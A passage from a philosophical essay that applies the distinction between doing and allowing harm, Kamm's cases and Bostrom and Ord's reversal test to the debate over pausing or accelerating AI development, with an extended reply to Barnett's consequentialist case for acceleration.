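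Kamm answers with a case in which everyone faces a loss. You are driving five healthy people to hospital for an antivenom, because snakes will soon reach the town and kill anyone without protection. A healthy person is blocking the road, and you can arrive in time only by running that person over. All six would lose the lives they now have if they died, but it still seems wrong to drive on. So aversion to losses can't be the whole explanation. Even so, the framing experiments are a good reason to distrust slogans about AI, because "a pause will kill millions" and "a pause will leave millions of people ill for longer" could describe the same deaths.

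Cushman and colleagues also found experimental support for the earlier worry that people's moral judgement of a behaviour affects whether they call it doing or allowing. The philosopher Colombo suggests that the distinction is a useful rule of thumb in ordinary cases but less reliable in unusual or poorly understood ones. Frontier AI is unusual, and we know little about how it could cause a catastrophe. People's immediate feeling that building it counts as doing harm is therefore weak evidence, and it is safer to rely on accounts of the distinction that philosophers have tested on simpler cases.

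### Faster, slower or the same

In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and Toby Ord propose a way to detect status quo bias. If someone thinks that increasing some quantity would have bad consequences overall, we should ask whether decreasing it would be bad too. If they say yes, they are claiming the present level is about as good as we can get, and they need to explain why. If they can't, we have reason to suspect they simply prefer things as they are. Bostrom and Ord's example was human intelligence.

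Applied to the speed of AI progress, the test is a problem for people who oppose both speeding it up and slowing it down. The present speed depends on things like the supply of chips and the competition between a few companies, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if these had produced the best possible speed. The test isn't a problem for supporters of a pause, who want progress to be slower, or for Barnett, who wants it to be faster.

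Someone could oppose both changes because a sudden halt might waste investment and be hard to reverse, while a sudden rush might leave no time for testing. These objections to abrupt change don't rule out slowing down gradually. Amodei's position, which rejects a pause but favours a slower pace, therefore passes the test.

The doctrine itself could provide another explanation. Suppose a government could bring AI forward by a year, which would cause two million more expected deaths from AI but prevent six million from disease. Delaying AI by a year would have the opposite effects. If deaths that the government causes count five times as much as deaths it allows, the two million count as ten million and outweigh the six million prevented, so bringing AI forward seems wrong. But delaying AI seems wrong too, because it would prevent two million deaths and lead to six million others. The government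 would then have to keep AI development at its current speed, whatever that was.

The doctrine gives special importance to the present situation because people who are now safe have a claim that others not endanger them. This looks like a bias towards the status quo, but Bostrom and Ord's test for that bias is about consequences, and a constraint isn't a claim about consequences. The driver in Rescue can agree that more people would survive if she drove on and still think that she may not do it.

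Bostrom and Ord also have a stronger version of the test, in which an outside event changes the quantity first. If an earthquake destroyed several chip factories and halved the speed of AI progress for ten years, Barnett could support returning to the old speed when the factories reopened, and a supporter of pausing could oppose it. But someone who opposes slowing down today and would also oppose speeding up after the earthquake may just prefer whatever speed they are used to.

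Supporters of a pause face a similar question about how capable AI systems should be. A pause on training would keep the most capable models roughly as they are, and few of its supporters want to go back to the models of 2023. They can defend this preference without appealing to the status quo, because people have had time to test today's models and learn how they fail. But this defense supports a pause only until testing catches up with the next models, so it is a poor argument for a permanent ban.

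### Barnett on acts and omissions

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) bases his case on the benefits AI could bring to billions of people alive today, including faster medical progress and greater prosperity. When someone in an online discussion asked him who had given AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives, he answered that he is a consequentialist and doesn't find the distinction between causing and allowing harm very compelling, especially for AI. He wrote elsewhere that if he got cancer and someone stopped others from developing the cure in time, he would think that person had harmed him, even if they called it a forgone benefit.

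One reader replied that you can sue a factory whose pollution gave you cancer, but you can't sue a scientist who retired a year before she would have found the cure. People have no right to a scientist's future work, and most of us would say the disease killed the patient. Barnett said that whether anyone can sue is irrelevant, because the patient is dead either way. He compared a government that bans AI development to someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head. He thought this was fundamentally different from choosing not to advance medicine, and that the difference mattered a lot for assigning blame.

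Barnett is right that a ban can prevent people from being saved. But his comparison with the surgeon is hard to reconcile with his rejection of the doctrine. If causing a death were no different from failing to prevent one, the scientist who retires early would be as much to blame as the government that bans her work. Barnett could reply that the relevant difference is the use of force. But a company that exposes people to a deadly risk without their agreement also forces that risk on them, and they have no more choice than the surgeon has.

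The strongest reply to Barnett starts from his own concern for people alive now. He objects to arguments in which an enormous number of possible future people outweighs everyone living today, and thinks they reduce billions of real people to a rounding error. The doctrine doesn't depend on how many future people there might be. The healthy 20-year-old in the earlier example could object that a company was risking her life, and her objection would be just as strong if no one were ever born after her. If the company answers that it expects to save more people than it kills, it is treating her as part of a total, which is what Barnett accuses his opponents of doing to the living.

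Barnett could answer that patients with cancer are real people too, and that a pause sacrifices them for the woman's safety. That is true of a state's ban if AI would have saved them. But under Woollard's defence their claims differ, because she is asking the company to leave her body alone, while they are asking for the results of work nobody has done yet. The patients may still have the better case if there are enough of them and the risk to her is small enough. Barnett admits that his case for acceleration depends largely on the risk being low, and he supports acceleration only with adequate safety measures. A defender of the doctrine could agree with him about building if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion, but the woman's objection would be much harder to answer if it were one in twenty.
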